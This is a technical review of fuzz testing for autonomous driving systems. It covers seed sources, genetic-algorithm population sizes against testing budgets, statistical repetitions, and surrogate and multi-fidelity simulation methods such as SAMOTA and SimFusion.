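Maps are the easiest source of seed scenarios. Kim and colleagues needed only a start and an end point near a chosen type of road. Wang and colleagues automated more of the work for ScenarioFuzz. Their program reads the map's road network, groups the points around each set of traffic lights into a junction, and groups the remaining points by location. For each place it stores the road type, the possible starting points and the paths that connect them. Processing five CARLA maps took 223 seconds. Map seeds take the ego vehicle to unusual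 places, such as a steep hill where Autoware stops for an obstacle that isn't there. They contain no encounters, so the fuzzer has to create them all.

Some fuzzers build their scenarios from official crash categories. AutoFuzz takes whole situations from the list published by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and MARL-OT bases the moves of its NPCs on NHTSA research, such as changing lanes and then moving back. This approach reaches common kinds of collision in a few runs. But the categories describe how human drivers crash, so they leave out failures such as a car getting lost under a bridge because its positioning software ignores altitude.

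Recorded traffic has realistic positions and speeds. The best-known datasets include the Waymo Open Dataset, nuScenes (Boston and Singapore) and highD (German motorways, filmed by drone). According to *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), researchers often use such data to train models that generate scenarios and to judge whether the results look real. Recordings show mostly uneventful driving, so a search that starts from them may need to change them a lot to find a failure. The other cars in a recording also don't react to the ADS. If the ADS brakes earlier than the original driver did, the car behind replays its recorded path and hits it. Testers must make the recorded cars react for the test to be fair, but the practitioners whom Song and colleagues interviewed can't yet modify many of their recordings freely.

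Seeds taken from crash reports start closer to dangerous situations. *Txt2Sce* (2025) uses a language model to turn accident reports into 33 seeds, then takes these apart, mutates the pieces and reassembles them into 4,373 valid scenarios, or about 130 per seed. It tested Autoware on them and traced some of the unexpected behaviour to specific defects in the source code. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) combines the written summary of a crash with its sketch to produce a program in Scenic, a language for describing driving scenes. The program can vary key elements from run to run while preserving the meaning of the crash. This suits crash reports, which rarely give exact speeds. Crash reports don't cover unreported events, including near misses and most cases where a car just stops.

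People and language models can also write seeds from scratch, including scenes that have never happened. There are few handwritten seeds. Language models produce plenty, but many don't run. *FaultGene* (2026) includes a baseline in which a model writes each Scenic program in one attempt. For a modular ADS, 68% of the programs compiled and 81% of those ran, so 55% were usable, compared with 53% for an end-to-end system. Programs that fail in the simulator use up some of the testing budget, but those that don't compile waste almost none.

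### Starting from a scenario that already failed

Fuzzers differ in whether they reuse failing scenarios in the search. BehAVExplor never uses a failing run as a parent, while the tool in *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* adds every failing mutant to its seeds. Naziri and Stocco's tool, Foresee, searches only around runs without failures. In addition to the failures Foresee found when run after DriveFuzz, it found 291 collisions in TransFuser and InterFuser on four maps and 30 in Apollo, all starting from failure-free scenarios.

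Bug2Scenario, which Cao and colleagues published in November 2026, starts from a failure and tries to keep it. A developer who has repaired a fault wants several versions of the failing scene, with different weather or traffic, to check that the repair holds and that later updates don't undo it. The versions are useless for this if they fail for some other reason. The tool works as follows:

1. It summarises the failing scenario, the oracle's result and the recorded moments just before the violation.
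2. A language model proposes an explanation and marks what it is unsure about. The tool condenses this into a root-cause pattern, which names the road users involved, how they interacted, the symptom and what must stay the same.
3. The model suggests variants in general terms, for instance a slower car on the same path in the rain. It doesn't choose coordinates.
4. Fixed rules turn each suggestion into a scenario file for DriveFuzz, and check that nobody starts off the road and that the route is possible.
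5. The scenario runs with Autoware in CARLA, and the tool sorts the result into one of four classes. A scenario is *invalid* if it can't run reliably. A run that works but triggers no relevant oracle is a *no-failure* case. A *different failure* has a symptom or a trace that doesn't match the original, and a *same-root-cause failure* matches on both.
6. People review the videos and traces, and their verdicts guide the next attempt.

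In one of the original failures, Autoware collided with a vehicle in its path. When the language model received only a scene summary and the label "collision", its new version of the scenario made Autoware run a red light instead. With the root-cause pattern, the new version kept the collision.

Cao and colleagues tested whether this holds in general by giving both methods the same 30 failures and six language models, with one new scenario for each combination.

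| Outcome (of 180 scenarios) | With root-cause pattern | With summary and label only |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid | 8 | 6 |
| No failure, or incomplete record | 78 | 87 |
| Different failure | 10 | 15 |
| Possibly the same failure | 84 | 72 |
| *After review:* same cause confirmed | 65 | 53 |
| *After review:* same cause in part, or borderline | 34 | 27 |

The difference in confirmed cases could be chance (*p* = 0.104). If borderline cases count too, the pattern leads 99 to 80 (*p* = 0.011). This second *p*-value is probably too low, because the test treats the 180 pairs as independent although they come from only 30 failures. Counting the borderline cases is also generous, because at least five of the 99 scenarios contain no violation. Only 94 of the scenarios made with the pattern triggered any oracle.

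Collisions were the hardest to preserve. The reviewers confirmed the cause in 11% of the variants of collisions, slightly fewer than without the pattern, and in 40% of the variants of red-light failures. A likely reason is that Autoware often can't act on traffic lights in CARLA, so a red-light failure still occurs after nearly any change, whereas a collision requires two road users to reach the same spot at the same time.

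For nine of the 30 failures, none of the six models produced a confirmed variant. The team then gave one model the earlier results and four more rounds. It generated 132 more scenarios and produced confirmed variants for three of the nine failures, succeeding on all three within the first two extra rounds.

### Do seeds matter more than the search?

Tu and colleagues found that better seeds roughly doubled the number of violations in four of the six systems. This doesn't show that seeds matter more than the search, because each fuzzer kept its search throughout. Kim and colleagues provide the closest figure for the search's effect. Starting from one seed, they found nearly twice as many violations with DriveFuzz's feedback (19) as without it (10).

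The short time budget also made the choice of seeds matter more. At DriveFuzz's average of 150 seconds per run, one simulator completes 144 runs in six hours, or fewer than four for each of the 40 seeds. DriveFuzz also leaves a seed at its first violation, so it found only slightly more than one violation per TrafficComposer seed (42 to 55 in total). The experiment therefore mostly measures how easily a few changes to a scene cause a failure. A longer search from poor seeds might or might not catch up.

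Ten repetitions are enough to rule out lucky mutations. They are weaker evidence against lucky seeds, because all the TrafficComposer scenes come from one pool that one team assembled, and it isn't clear whether each repetition drew a new sample from it. If not, the Apollo result depends on ten scenes. The team also counted violations without removing duplicates, so better seeds may have triggered the same faults more often instead of revealing new ones.

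Wang and colleagues come closer to separating the effect of the seeds from that of the search. They ran DriveFuzz on its own, DriveFuzz with their map seeds, and ScenarioFuzz, which has the same seeds and a better search. The table shows average violations, with the number of runs in brackets. LAV and NEAT are end-to-end research systems, and Basic Agent is a simple driver that comes with CARLA.

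| ADS | DriveFuzz | DriveFuzz with map seeds | ScenarioFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoware | 32 (61) | 35 (78) | 38 (72) |
| Basic Agent | 34 (95) | 75 (344) | 90 (298) |
| Behavior Agent | 62 (100) | 65 (303) | 120 (346) |
| LAV | 23 (40) | 33 (75) | 55 (88) |
| NEAT | 15 (35) | 22 (66) | 22 (76) |
| TransFuser | 33 (58) | 84 (132) | 85 (113) |

Across the six systems, the seeds added 115 violations and the better search added another 96. Almost all of the gain came from the seeds for TransFuser and from the search for Behavior Agent. The seeds helped partly because their routes were much shorter, which let DriveFuzz complete about two and a half times as many runs, even though the share of runs that failed fell in five of the six systems. The comparison doesn't fully separate the effects of seeds and search, because the fuzzer also uses the map data to determine where it can place NPCs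 later.

Seeds seem to matter less if the NPCs can adapt during a run. PToP steers traffic towards the ego vehicle as the scenario runs. In tests by Liang and colleagues, 22.8% of runs with its carefully chosen starting positions led to a violation, compared with 19.9% of runs with random positions and the same steering. They also report that PToP found 91.31 violations in six hours and TARGET found 40.5, and take this as evidence for search. This comparison was supposed to cover only the three kinds of violation that both tools detect, on Apollo and Autoware together. But 91.31 is also PToP's average on Apollo alone with red-light violations included, so the comparison may overstate the gap.

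The seed can even determine whether a search finds any violations. Wang and colleagues ran AV-Fuzzer and ScenarioFuzz on Autoware for six hours each at three locations. On a straight road, AV-Fuzzer found 60 violations and ScenarioFuzz found 33. At a T-junction the numbers were 4 and 40, and at a crossroads 0 and 25. AV-Fuzzer's cars always start from the same positions, and at the crossroads none of the maneuvers it could assign them crossed the ego vehicle's path.

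## Population size against testing budget

Once the seeds are ready, the tester has to decide how many scenarios to run in each generation. That choice also fixes the number of generations, because the testing budget is limited:

generations = budget ÷ (population × time per run)

In AV-Fuzzer's experiments, a run took 3.6 minutes, so ten hours on one road allowed about 166 runs. That is enough for 41 generations of 4 scenarios or 3 generations of 50. With a fixed budget, a larger population gives the search more starting points but leaves fewer generations to improve them.

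At one extreme, a population of 166 leaves only one generation and no selection, which is random search. At the other, the population is 1, and the fuzzer repeatedly changes a single scenario and keeps the changes that help, which is hill climbing.

### What each extreme costs

Suppose the ADS fails in a region that covers 2% of all possible scenarios, and the first population is random. The chance that at least one of *N* scenarios lands in the region is 1 − 0.98<sup>*N*</sup>. This is 8% for a population of 4 and 64% for a population of 50.

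A small population can still reach a failure region later if the fitness score improves as the search approaches it. But for some failures, the score doesn't improve on the way. In the AutoFuzz scene with the hidden pedestrian, the crash happened only in a narrow band of speeds, with safe speeds above and below it, and the search depends on luck to find a band like that.

The same formula shows when a genetic algorithm is worth using. Over the full 166 runs, random search would have a 96% chance of hitting the 2% region. If the region covered only 0.1% of the space, the chance would be 15%, and a useful fitness score could make a large difference.

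A small population also loses variety sooner. In *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, Goldberg and Deb calculate the takeover time, which is the number of generations until copies of the best individual fill all but one place in the population, starting from a single copy and with no mutation or crossover.

For binary tournaments the derivation is short. A tournament picks a scenario other than the best only if both contestants are others. If the others make up a share *Q* of the population, they make up *Q*² in the next generation, then *Q*⁴, and so on. The share starts at 1 − 1/*N* and has to fall to 1/*N*, which takes about

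*t* = (ln *N* + ln ln *N*) / ln 2

generations. For a population of 4 this is about 2.5, and for 50 it is about 7.6.

In the ten-hour budget, a population of 4 runs for 41 generations but loses its variety after two or three, and from then on nearly all exploration comes from mutation. A population of 50 runs for three generations, so selection acts only twice, and by the end the best scenario has about four copies. The number of generations equals the takeover time at a population of roughly 25.

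The estimate depends on how the fuzzer selects. AV-Fuzzer uses roulette-wheel selection, for which Goldberg and Deb derive a takeover time that grows with *N* ln *N*. If the scores are spread evenly between zero and the maximum, takeover takes about 4 generations for a population of 4 and about 190 for a population of 50. Roulette-wheel selection therefore hardly steers a large population unless the tool increases the differences between scores.

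Many fuzzers apply stronger selection pressure than the tournament formula implies, because they pool parents and children and keep the best of both. The best scenario wins two tournaments and also survives, so its copies roughly triple in each early generation and fill a population of 50 in about four generations. Rejecting near-duplicates, as AutoFuzz does, removes exact copies but leaves close relatives.

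Small populations lose variety even when every scenario scores the same. If each new scenario gets a parent at random, some scenarios have no offspring by chance, and their lines end. On average, all the survivors descend from a single ancestor after about six generations in a population of 4 scenarios, and after about 100 in a population of 50. This effect is called genetic drift or selection noise. Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini (2025) stress in *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms* that it directly affects how well the algorithm performs.

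### The lane-keeping experiments from Graz

Researchers at Graz University of Technology have tested these settings on driving functions, starting with *Performance Comparison of Two Search-Based Testing Strategies for ADAS System Validation* (Klück, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2019). The paper compares three ways to test a driver-assistance function (ADAS): a genetic algorithm, random testing, and simulated annealing, which changes one scenario at a time and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck. Each search aimed for a low time to collision, the number of seconds until two vehicles would touch if neither changed speed, and stopped when it got below a set threshold or ran out of iterations. The genetic algorithm needed the fewest runs.

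Klampfl, Klück and Wotawa (2024) then studied the settings themselves in *Using genetic algorithms for automating automated lane-keeping system testing*, which first appeared online in November 2022. The system under test keeps a car in its lane, and each test case is a road, represented as a curve defined by a few control points. The search moves these points until the road forces the car off its intended path. Moving one point reshapes the whole road, as with the Bézier curves in *Automatic Generation of Challenging Road Networks for ALKS Testing* (Klück, Klampfl and Wotawa, 2021).

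One study compared several variants of its search, each with several configurations of the genetic algorithm, against another search method and two random road generators. Every variant performed better with particular settings, and population size was the most influential setting for each. But the improvement from the best settings was statistically significant for only one method.

These results are compatible because the most influential setting can still have a small effect. Population size is the first setting for a tester to check, but tuning it may improve results by no more than the ordinary variation between two runs of the same search. The result may also depend on the encoding. If one mutation redraws the whole road, children resemble their parents less than they do in a fuzzer that changes one car's speed, so inherited variety probably matters less.

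A later experiment found more benefit from tuning. In *Utilizing Genetic Algorithms for Generating Critical Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Driving Functions*, Kluck, Sumann and Wotawa (2024) connected a genetic algorithm to a traffic simulator and scored each scenario by how much emergency braking it took to prevent a crash. They compared settings copied from earlier papers with settings chosen by design of experiments, a method that varies several settings at once according to a plan so that their effects can be separated. The settings chosen this way led to more critical and more varied scenarios than the copied ones, and both beat random testing.

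Settings copied from a paper suit that paper's simulator, fields and budget, so it's unsurprising that they did worse elsewhere. But tuning all 16 combinations of four settings with two values each would take 160 hours at ten hours per run, before any run is repeated. That is reasonable for a team that will use the same set-up for months, but not for a single ten-hour search.

### What the fuzzers use

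The last column of the table gives the takeover time for binary tournaments under each published setting. SimFusion is Sorokin and colleagues' tool for choosing between simulators. The SimFusion figures are for the baseline they compared it with, an ordinary search that runs every scenario in a high-fidelity simulator.

| Fuzzer and test | Population | Runs | Time per run | Generations | Takeover time |
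|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV-Fuzzer, Apollo | 4 | 166 | 3.6 min | 41 | 2.5 |
| AutoFuzz, LBC | 50 | 1,200 | 40 s | 24 | 7.6 |
| AutoFuzz, Apollo | 10 | 240 | – | 24 | 4.5 |
| LawBreaker, Apollo | 20 | 420 | – | 21 | 5.9 |
| SimFusion's baseline, emergency braking | 20 | 360 | 30 s | 18 | 5.9 |
| SimFusion's baseline, cut-in | 15 | 320 | 28 s | 21 | 5.3 |
| SimFusion's baseline, lane change | 10 | 70 | 320 s | 7 | 4.5 |

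Five of the seven searches last between 18 and 24 generations, or three to five takeover times. Population sizes differ by a factor of five but grow with the number of runs, so the number of generations stays about the same. This looks more like a shared habit than a result of tuning. Sorokin and colleagues say they relied on preliminary runs and best practice.

Their lane-change test is the exception because each run took more than five minutes, so they cut the population to 10 and raised the budget to six hours. Even so, the baseline completed only six to nine generations, enough for one takeover but little refinement afterwards.

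The figures in AV-Fuzzer's row are uncertain. The population of 4 comes from the diagram of the algorithm, because Li and colleagues give no number in their text. The 41 generations include those of the local fuzzer, which ran five generations around each near miss. The urban street had eight near misses, so at four scenarios per generation the local fuzzer would have used 160 of the 166 runs. That would have left the main search six runs to find all eight near misses, so the local searches presumably stopped early or ran fewer scenarios.

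### Runs or hours

A budget in hours measures the time the tester uses, but a fuzzer can do better under it for reasons unrelated to its search, such as a faster graphics card or the shorter routes that ScenarioFuzz's map seeds gave DriveFuzz.

Biagiola, Peltomäki and colleagues (2023) report in *SBFT Tool Competition 2023* that the number of tests varied widely between tools under the same time limit. Six tools each had three hours of real time to generate roads that would make a driving agent leave its lane. Against the simulator's built-in driver, at up to 70 km/h, the tools averaged between 224 and 736 tests. Against Dave-2, a neural network that steers from camera images, they averaged between 104 and 530 tests at up to 25 km/h.

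Against the built-in driver, WOGAN generated the most roads (736) but caused 23 failures, while the winner, CRAG, caused 43 with 278 roads. Nearly half of WOGAN's roads were invalid, for instance because they crossed themselves or had bends that were too sharp, and the competition's framework filters such roads out. A budget of 300 tests would have included these invalid roads, even though they needed no simulation. If the budget is a number of runs, only scenarios that reach the simulator should count toward it.

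A testing budget counted in simulation runs leaves out work done outside the simulator. This does not matter for AutoFuzz, which prepares a generation in seconds, but it matters for a tool like SimADFuzz, which trains a model on simulated driving before the first fuzzing run.

It's best to report both population size and testing budget, and to show results at more than one budget, since a tool that leads after 200 runs may trail after 2,000. Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases for Autonomous Driving*. Their tool looks for pairs of scenarios in which a change, such as added fog, should affect the driving in a predictable way but doesn't. In tests on InterFuser, it outperformed the baselines across a wide range of budgets and settings.

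### Restarting or carrying on

A fuzzer can compensate for a small population by restarting its search. AV-Fuzzer's restart rule needs five generations of scores for comparison, so the fuzzer can't restart before about the sixth generation. A run of 41 generations therefore has room for about six searches of seven generations each.

Six searches with 4 scenarios each and a single search with 24 both start from 24 random points, which gives a 38% chance of starting inside a 2% region. Both would also last about seven generations on the same budget. All 24 scenarios compete in the single search, so one family can take over within about six generations. Separate searches keep each family within its own group of four, and each restart can move away from places the fuzzer has already tried.

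Several small, separate searches are better for collecting different failures, while a single large population is better for reaching one failure that is hard to find. The large population can put all its later runs into the most promising region, whereas each small search may run out of budget before it reaches the failure.

Neither a larger population nor more generations helps when the scenario encoding limits which crashes the search can find. AV-Fuzzer found no new type of crash after its first 20 hours, even with restarts. The remaining hours are then better used on another road or with a pedestrian added than on more generations.

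### Random search as the baseline

Every fuzzer should beat random search, which has no settings, is easy to run in parallel and cannot get stuck in a local optimum. The comparison is fair only if random search uses the same fields, limits, oracle and duplicate filter as the fuzzer.

*Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful recent comparison. It tests two driving controllers on a two-lane motorway in HighwayEnv, a simple two-dimensional simulator, where one other car tries to cause a crash. An automatic check discards crashes in which the other car left the ego vehicle no safe distance. Each method had 4,000 runs, and the team repeated every experiment at least ten times.

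In the first comparison, a genetic algorithm evolved the other car's complete sequence of actions. A run lasts up to 40 steps, with five possible actions at each, so there are about 10<sup>28</sup> possible sequences. The genetic algorithm found clearly more distinct failures than random actions did, for both controllers.

Dynasto has two stages. A learning agent uses 3,000 runs to find actions that cause crashes. A genetic algorithm with a population of 100 then uses the other 1,000 runs, or ten generations, to replay those actions from different starting positions, lanes and speeds. Replacing the genetic algorithm with random search in the second stage made less difference. For the second controller, the genetic algorithm found 31% more failures than random search.

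This is roughly what the 2% calculation predicts. By the second stage, Dynasto already has actions that have caused a crash, so many nearby starting positions will cause one too, and random search finds them easily. Guided search helps more in the first comparison, where failures are a tiny share of the possibilities.

The genetic algorithm's advantage over random search almost disappears when the team counts kinds of failure. The team grouped the failures by the sequence of events before the crash, such as a cut-in followed by braking. The genetic algorithm found about 10% more groups, which was not a significant difference. The earlier rerun of AV-Fuzzer on Apollo 7.0 had a similar result. A tester who wants a varied list of failures should therefore consider giving part of the budget to random scenarios.

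### How many repetitions

Two runs of the same fuzzer can produce very different results. In the emergency-braking test, Sorokin and colleagues ran their high-fidelity baseline six times for three hours each and found 69, 32, 150, 74, 85 and 47 failures. A single run could have made the baseline look about twice as good as its average, or about half as good.

The usual remedy is to repeat each experiment and apply the rank-sum test, also called the Wilcoxon or Mann–Whitney test. It ranks the results of both tools together and calculates the probability that chance alone would separate them at least this much. Researchers usually call a difference significant if this probability, the *p*-value, is below 0.05.

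With few repetitions the test can't reach that threshold. The most extreme outcome is that every run of one tool beats every run of the other, and with *n* runs each, chance produces it with a probability of 2 divided by the number of ways to choose *n* items from 2*n*:

| Repetitions per tool | Smallest possible *p*-value |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 0.002 |
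| 10 | 0.00001 |

DriveFuzz evaluated its own feedback with three repetitions, and the comparison of Causal-Fuzzer with competing tools used two per road situation. Both are too few to reach significance in this statistical test. Four repetitions are enough only if the tools' results don't overlap at all.

A statistically significant difference may still be small, so researchers also report an effect size. One common measure, Â<sub>12</sub>, is the probability that a randomly chosen run of one tool beats a randomly chosen run of the other, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means no difference. Humeniuk and colleagues use Cliff's delta, which rescales Â<sub>12</sub> to run from −1 to 1 and equals 2Â<sub>12</sub> − 1.

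The cut-in test in the SimFusion experiments shows why averages aren't enough. The high-fidelity baseline found 135, 120, 182, 165, 59 and 111 failures in its six runs, an average of 129. A second baseline, which replaced some of the simulations with a learned model, found 123, 30, 15, 125, 117 and 116, an average of 88. The first average is almost 50% higher, and the first baseline found more failures in 26 of the 36 possible pairs of runs, so Â<sub>12</sub> is 0.72 and Cliff's delta is 0.44. But the *p*-value is 0.24, so a gap this large would turn up by chance in about one comparison out of four.

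The number of repetitions needed depends on the size of the difference to be detected. In the three SimFusion tests, the standard deviation of the high-fidelity baseline's failure count was between 34% and 54% of its average. A rough calculation with the usual formula for comparing two averages gives about six repetitions per tool to reliably detect a doubling of failures, and between 8 and 20 to detect a 50% increase. At three hours per run, 20 repetitions of two tools take 120 hours.

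Comparing many tools at once also makes false positives more likely. Five tools make ten pairs, and if all five were equally good, ten tests at the 0.05 threshold would produce at least one false positive up to 40% of the time. A stricter threshold corrects for this but requires more repetitions. Repetitions average out only the randomness of the search and can't show whether a tool happened to suit the road or the ADS, so testing a second system is often more useful than running another ten repetitions on the first.

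### Choosing a population size

The following procedure is a rule of thumb that combines the hit probability, the takeover time and the settings in the table. It is worth checking by experiment if time allows.

1. **Time a sample.** Run about 20 random scenarios with the ADS and take the average time, including loading. Divide the budget by this time to get the number of runs. If several simulators run in parallel, multiply by their number.
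2. **Count the failures in the sample.** If two or more of the 20 scenarios fail, random scenarios with a duplicate filter will probably fill the list of failures on their own. A genetic algorithm is more useful if none or one fails.
3. **Set aside about a tenth of the runs.** The fuzzer will need them to replay violations, because some simulators don't give the same result twice.
4. **Find the largest sensible population.** The search should last at least two takeover times, one to concentrate on the best scenarios and one to refine them. This limits the population to about 8 for 70 runs, 15 for 166, 27 for 360 and 72 for 1,200.
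5. **Check that the first population can find something.** A population of 15 has a 79% chance of hitting a region that covers a tenth of the space, and a population of 4 has a 34% chance. If the largest sensible population has a poor chance, the budget is too small for the number of fields. Fixing the weather or removing a vehicle then helps more than changing the population.
6. **Round to a multiple of the number of simulators.** With four simulators, a generation of 10 takes as long as a generation of 12.
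7. **Decide in advance when to restart.** A reasonable point is when the best score hasn't improved for one takeover time. If the new search only repeats known failures, the fuzzer should move to another road.
8. **Tune only for repeated use.** If the team will run the same set-up many times, it can also try half and double the chosen population, with at least five repetitions of each. For three sizes and ten-hour searches, that takes 150 hours.

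## SimFusion, deciding which variants deserve an expensive simulation

The previous section treated the time per run as fixed. A fuzzer can lower the average time if it can predict which variants don't need a full simulation. There should be many of these, because most variants in a search are uneventful.

The older approach is to train a surrogate model on past runs and use its predictions in place of some simulations. *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* (Nejati, Sorokin and colleagues, 2023) classified 14 papers on the idea, the earliest from 2014. Eight used the model to predict fitness, and the others used it to choose where new tests come from or which to keep.

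### Predicting the score

An early driving example is *Testing Advanced Driver Assistance Systems using Multi-objective Search and Neural Networks* (2016), by Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues. The system under test warned drivers about pedestrians ahead in poor visibility. Each scenario had five fields: the car's speed and the pedestrian's speed, direction and two coordinates. Three measures of danger, such as the minimum distance, guided an NSGA-II search. For each measure, the team trained a neural network to predict the value from the five fields, and estimated the margin around the prediction that contains the true value 95% of the time.

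Each new variant therefore has a best case and a worst case before the tool simulates it. Suppose the only measure is minimum distance, and the search keeps the two most dangerous scenarios, currently at 2 m and 5 m. Variant X has a predicted distance of 9 ± 3 m and variant Y has 4 ± 3 m. Y's distance could be as low as 1 m, so the tool simulates it and gets 4.5 m, which replaces the scenario at 5 m. X's distance is at best 6 m, which is still larger than both 2 m and 4.5 m, so the tool drops X without simulating it.

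If no variant turns out more dangerous than its best case, the search keeps the same scenarios it would have kept after simulating everything. With a 95% margin, a variant is more dangerous than its best case about 2.5% of the time. An inaccurate model does fairly little harm because its margins are wide, so nearly every best case looks promising and the tool simulates nearly everything.

*Testing Vision-Based Control Systems Using Learnable Evolutionary Algorithms* (Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues, 2018) used decision trees to mark the regions where failures are common, and searched inside them. This method found 78% more distinct critical scenarios than the ordinary search. When Nejati and colleagues repeated the experiment on an automated parking system, with ten five-hour runs, the method led early on, but by the end the ordinary search had caught up on the standard measures of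 solution quality. The method still found many more distinct critical scenarios, but two scenarios counted as distinct if they differed in a single field, as almost any two scenarios that include speeds do.

### SAMOTA

SAMOTA relies on predictions much more heavily. In *Efficient Online Testing for DNN-Enabled Systems using Surrogate-Assisted and Many-Objective Optimization*, Ul Haq, Shin and Briand (2022) tested Pylot, a modular ADS with several neural networks, in CARLA. Each run took 5 to 10 minutes, so their two-hour budget allowed only about 12 to 24 runs. They tried to make Pylot violate as many as possible of six requirements, such as staying in the lane and avoiding pedestrians.

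After simulating a small first population, SAMOTA alternates between a global and a local search:

1. In the global search, it trains three small models of different types for each requirement not yet broken, using every scenario simulated so far, and combines their predictions. It evolves a population on these predictions alone. Then it simulates at most two scenarios per requirement: the one with the most dangerous prediction, and the one on which the three models disagree most. The second may be harmless, but its result teaches the models the most.
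2. In the local search, it takes the most dangerous 20% of the simulated scenarios, sorts them into clusters of similar ones, and trains a separate model for each cluster. It evolves scenarios on each model and simulates the best.

SAMOTA completed more than 800 generations in two hours this way. MOSA and a related algorithm, FITEST, had to simulate every scenario and completed about five. Over 20 repetitions, SAMOTA found violations of significantly more requirements than either, with an Â<sub>12</sub> of about 0.75. Neither MOSA nor FITEST was significantly better than random search, which is unsurprising after five generations.

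Ul Haq and colleagues also gave SAMOTA a head start of 587 scenarios that they had already simulated. At 5 to 10 minutes each, that is 49 to 98 hours of simulation. The advantage disappeared within 80 minutes, so a tester without such data has little reason to collect it.

A model like this has to predict, from a few fields, how the ADS's perception, planning and control will behave together over a whole run. A small change in one field can reverse the outcome, as with AutoFuzz's hidden pedestrian. The models also use up testing time, as SAMOTA's did in the BehAVExplor experiments.

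A faster search doesn't help when its predictions are wrong. In the cut-in test by Sorokin and colleagues, the surrogate baseline accepted a prediction only if its whole error margin lay on one side of the pass/fail line. It evaluated an average of 825 variants per search, compared with 320 for the search that simulated every variant, but it didn't find more failures, as the previous section showed.

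### Predicting agreement between two simulators

SimFusion, which Sorokin and colleagues published in 2026, estimates whether a simulator that needs less compute would give the same verdict on a scenario as one that needs more, rather than how dangerous the scenario is. If the two would probably agree, the simulator that needs less compute is enough.

The team tested two driving stacks. Autoware Mini is a compact Python version of Autoware that the University of Tartu runs on a Lexus. FrenetiX is a motion planner that the Technical University of Munich runs on a Volkswagen van. Each had one simulator of each kind:

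| Test | Expensive simulator | Cheap simulator | Average time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoware Mini, emergency braking | CARLA, with lidar and full physics | true positions, simple equations of motion | 30 s against 16 s |
| Autoware Mini, cut-in | the same | the same | 28 s against 15 s |
| FrenetiX, lane change on a motorway | BeamNG.tech, with photorealistic scenes and detailed physics | CommonRoad, in two dimensions | 320 s against 80 s |

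The cheap simulators are only two to four times as fast, which limits the possible savings.

Before any fuzzing, the team ran 592 sample scenarios in both simulators of a pair. The verdicts matched for 78.5% of the Autoware scenarios and 62.3% of the FrenetiX ones. Nearly all the matches were safe runs, and only 1.7% of scenarios failed in both simulators. Searching only in the faster simulator was therefore of little use. In the cut-in test, each such search ran more than 600 scenarios, and none found a failure that also occurred in the slower simulator.

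A mismatch can be a false alarm, where only the fast simulator reports a failure, or a missed failure, where only the slow one does. False alarms waste effort, while missed failures are never found. Sorokin and colleagues write that missed failures were more common, but their precision and recall figures imply the opposite. For every failure that both simulators reported, they give about 14 false alarms and 8 missed failures in one stack, and 10 and 3 in the other. Either the statement or the figures must be wrong, and what the classifier learned to recognise depends on which.

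The classifier takes a scenario's fields and returns the probability that the simulators agree. The team tried four common types of classifier and kept the best for each test. They report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 0.87 for braking, 0.86 for the cut-in and 0.75 for the lane change. If agreement is the positive class, a rule that always predicted agreement would score about 0.88 on the Autoware scenarios and 0.77 on the FrenetiX ones, so the F1 scores alone don't show that the classifier is useful. It has to be judged by what it does during a search.

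### The search and the 0.8 threshold

Apart from choosing a simulator, SimFusion runs the usual genetic algorithm:

1. It draws a first population that covers the range of every field evenly.
2. It computes the probability of agreement for each scenario. Above 0.8, the scenario runs in the cheap simulator. Otherwise it runs in the expensive one.
3. It applies the same fitness functions and oracle to the recorded run, whichever simulator produced it.
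4. It breeds new scenarios in the usual way and sends each one to a simulator by the same rule, until the time is up.

After each search, the team reran the cheap simulator's failures in the expensive one and counted only those that recurred.

A scenario with a 0.93 probability that the two simulators agree would go to the fast simulator. One with a probability of 0.66 would go to the slow simulator, even though the two would probably agree, because a wrong result does more harm than an unnecessary run. An unnecessary slow run wastes about 14 seconds in the braking test, whereas a wrong "safe" result from the fast simulator discards a real failure and steers the search away from it.

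SimFusion sets the threshold with the Youden index, which picks the value that maximises the sum of the share of agreements and the share of disagreements correctly recognised. This treats missing an agreement and missing a disagreement as equally bad. A tester who worries more about missed failures would want a higher threshold, which would require more of the compute-intensive simulations.

SimFusion also ranks scenarios from both simulators together. If the car in the faster simulator stops a little more sharply than CARLA's, scenarios run there look safer and lose tournaments they should have won. Sorokin and colleagues acknowledge that such differences can change which scenarios survive.

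### More failures, but hardly more tests

Each method ran six searches per test, for a total of more than 27,000 simulations and about 480 hours of computing. The table shows the average number of confirmed failures per search.

| Test and budget | Cheap only | Expensive only | Surrogate | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking, 3 hours | 17 | 76 | 164 | 247 |
| Cut-in, 2.5 hours | 0 | 129 | 88 | 177 |
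| Lane change, 6 hours | 6 | 16 | 37 | 44 |

On average across the three tests, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as the expensive-only search and 1.6 times as many as the surrogate. It also used 31% fewer expensive simulations (3,085 instead of 4,500).

Sorokin and colleagues report that all the differences are statistically significant with large effects. The counts for the individual searches support this in four of SimFusion's six comparisons with the expensive-only search and the surrogate. In the lane-change test, SimFusion beat the surrogate in only 20 of the 36 possible pairs of searches (counting a tie as half), and about 18 would be expected by chance. In the cut-in test, it beat the expensive-only search in 30 of 36 pairs, but the two-sided *p*-value is about 0.065, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

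SimFusion led mostly because a higher share of its tests failed, and running more tests was only a small part of its lead. It ran 4,997 scenarios, 11% more than the 4,500 run by the expensive-only search. It still sent 62% of its scenarios to the expensive simulator, and in the cut-in test it completed slightly fewer tests than the expensive-only search. In the braking test, the share of tests that failed rose from about 21% with the expensive-only search to 60% with SimFusion.

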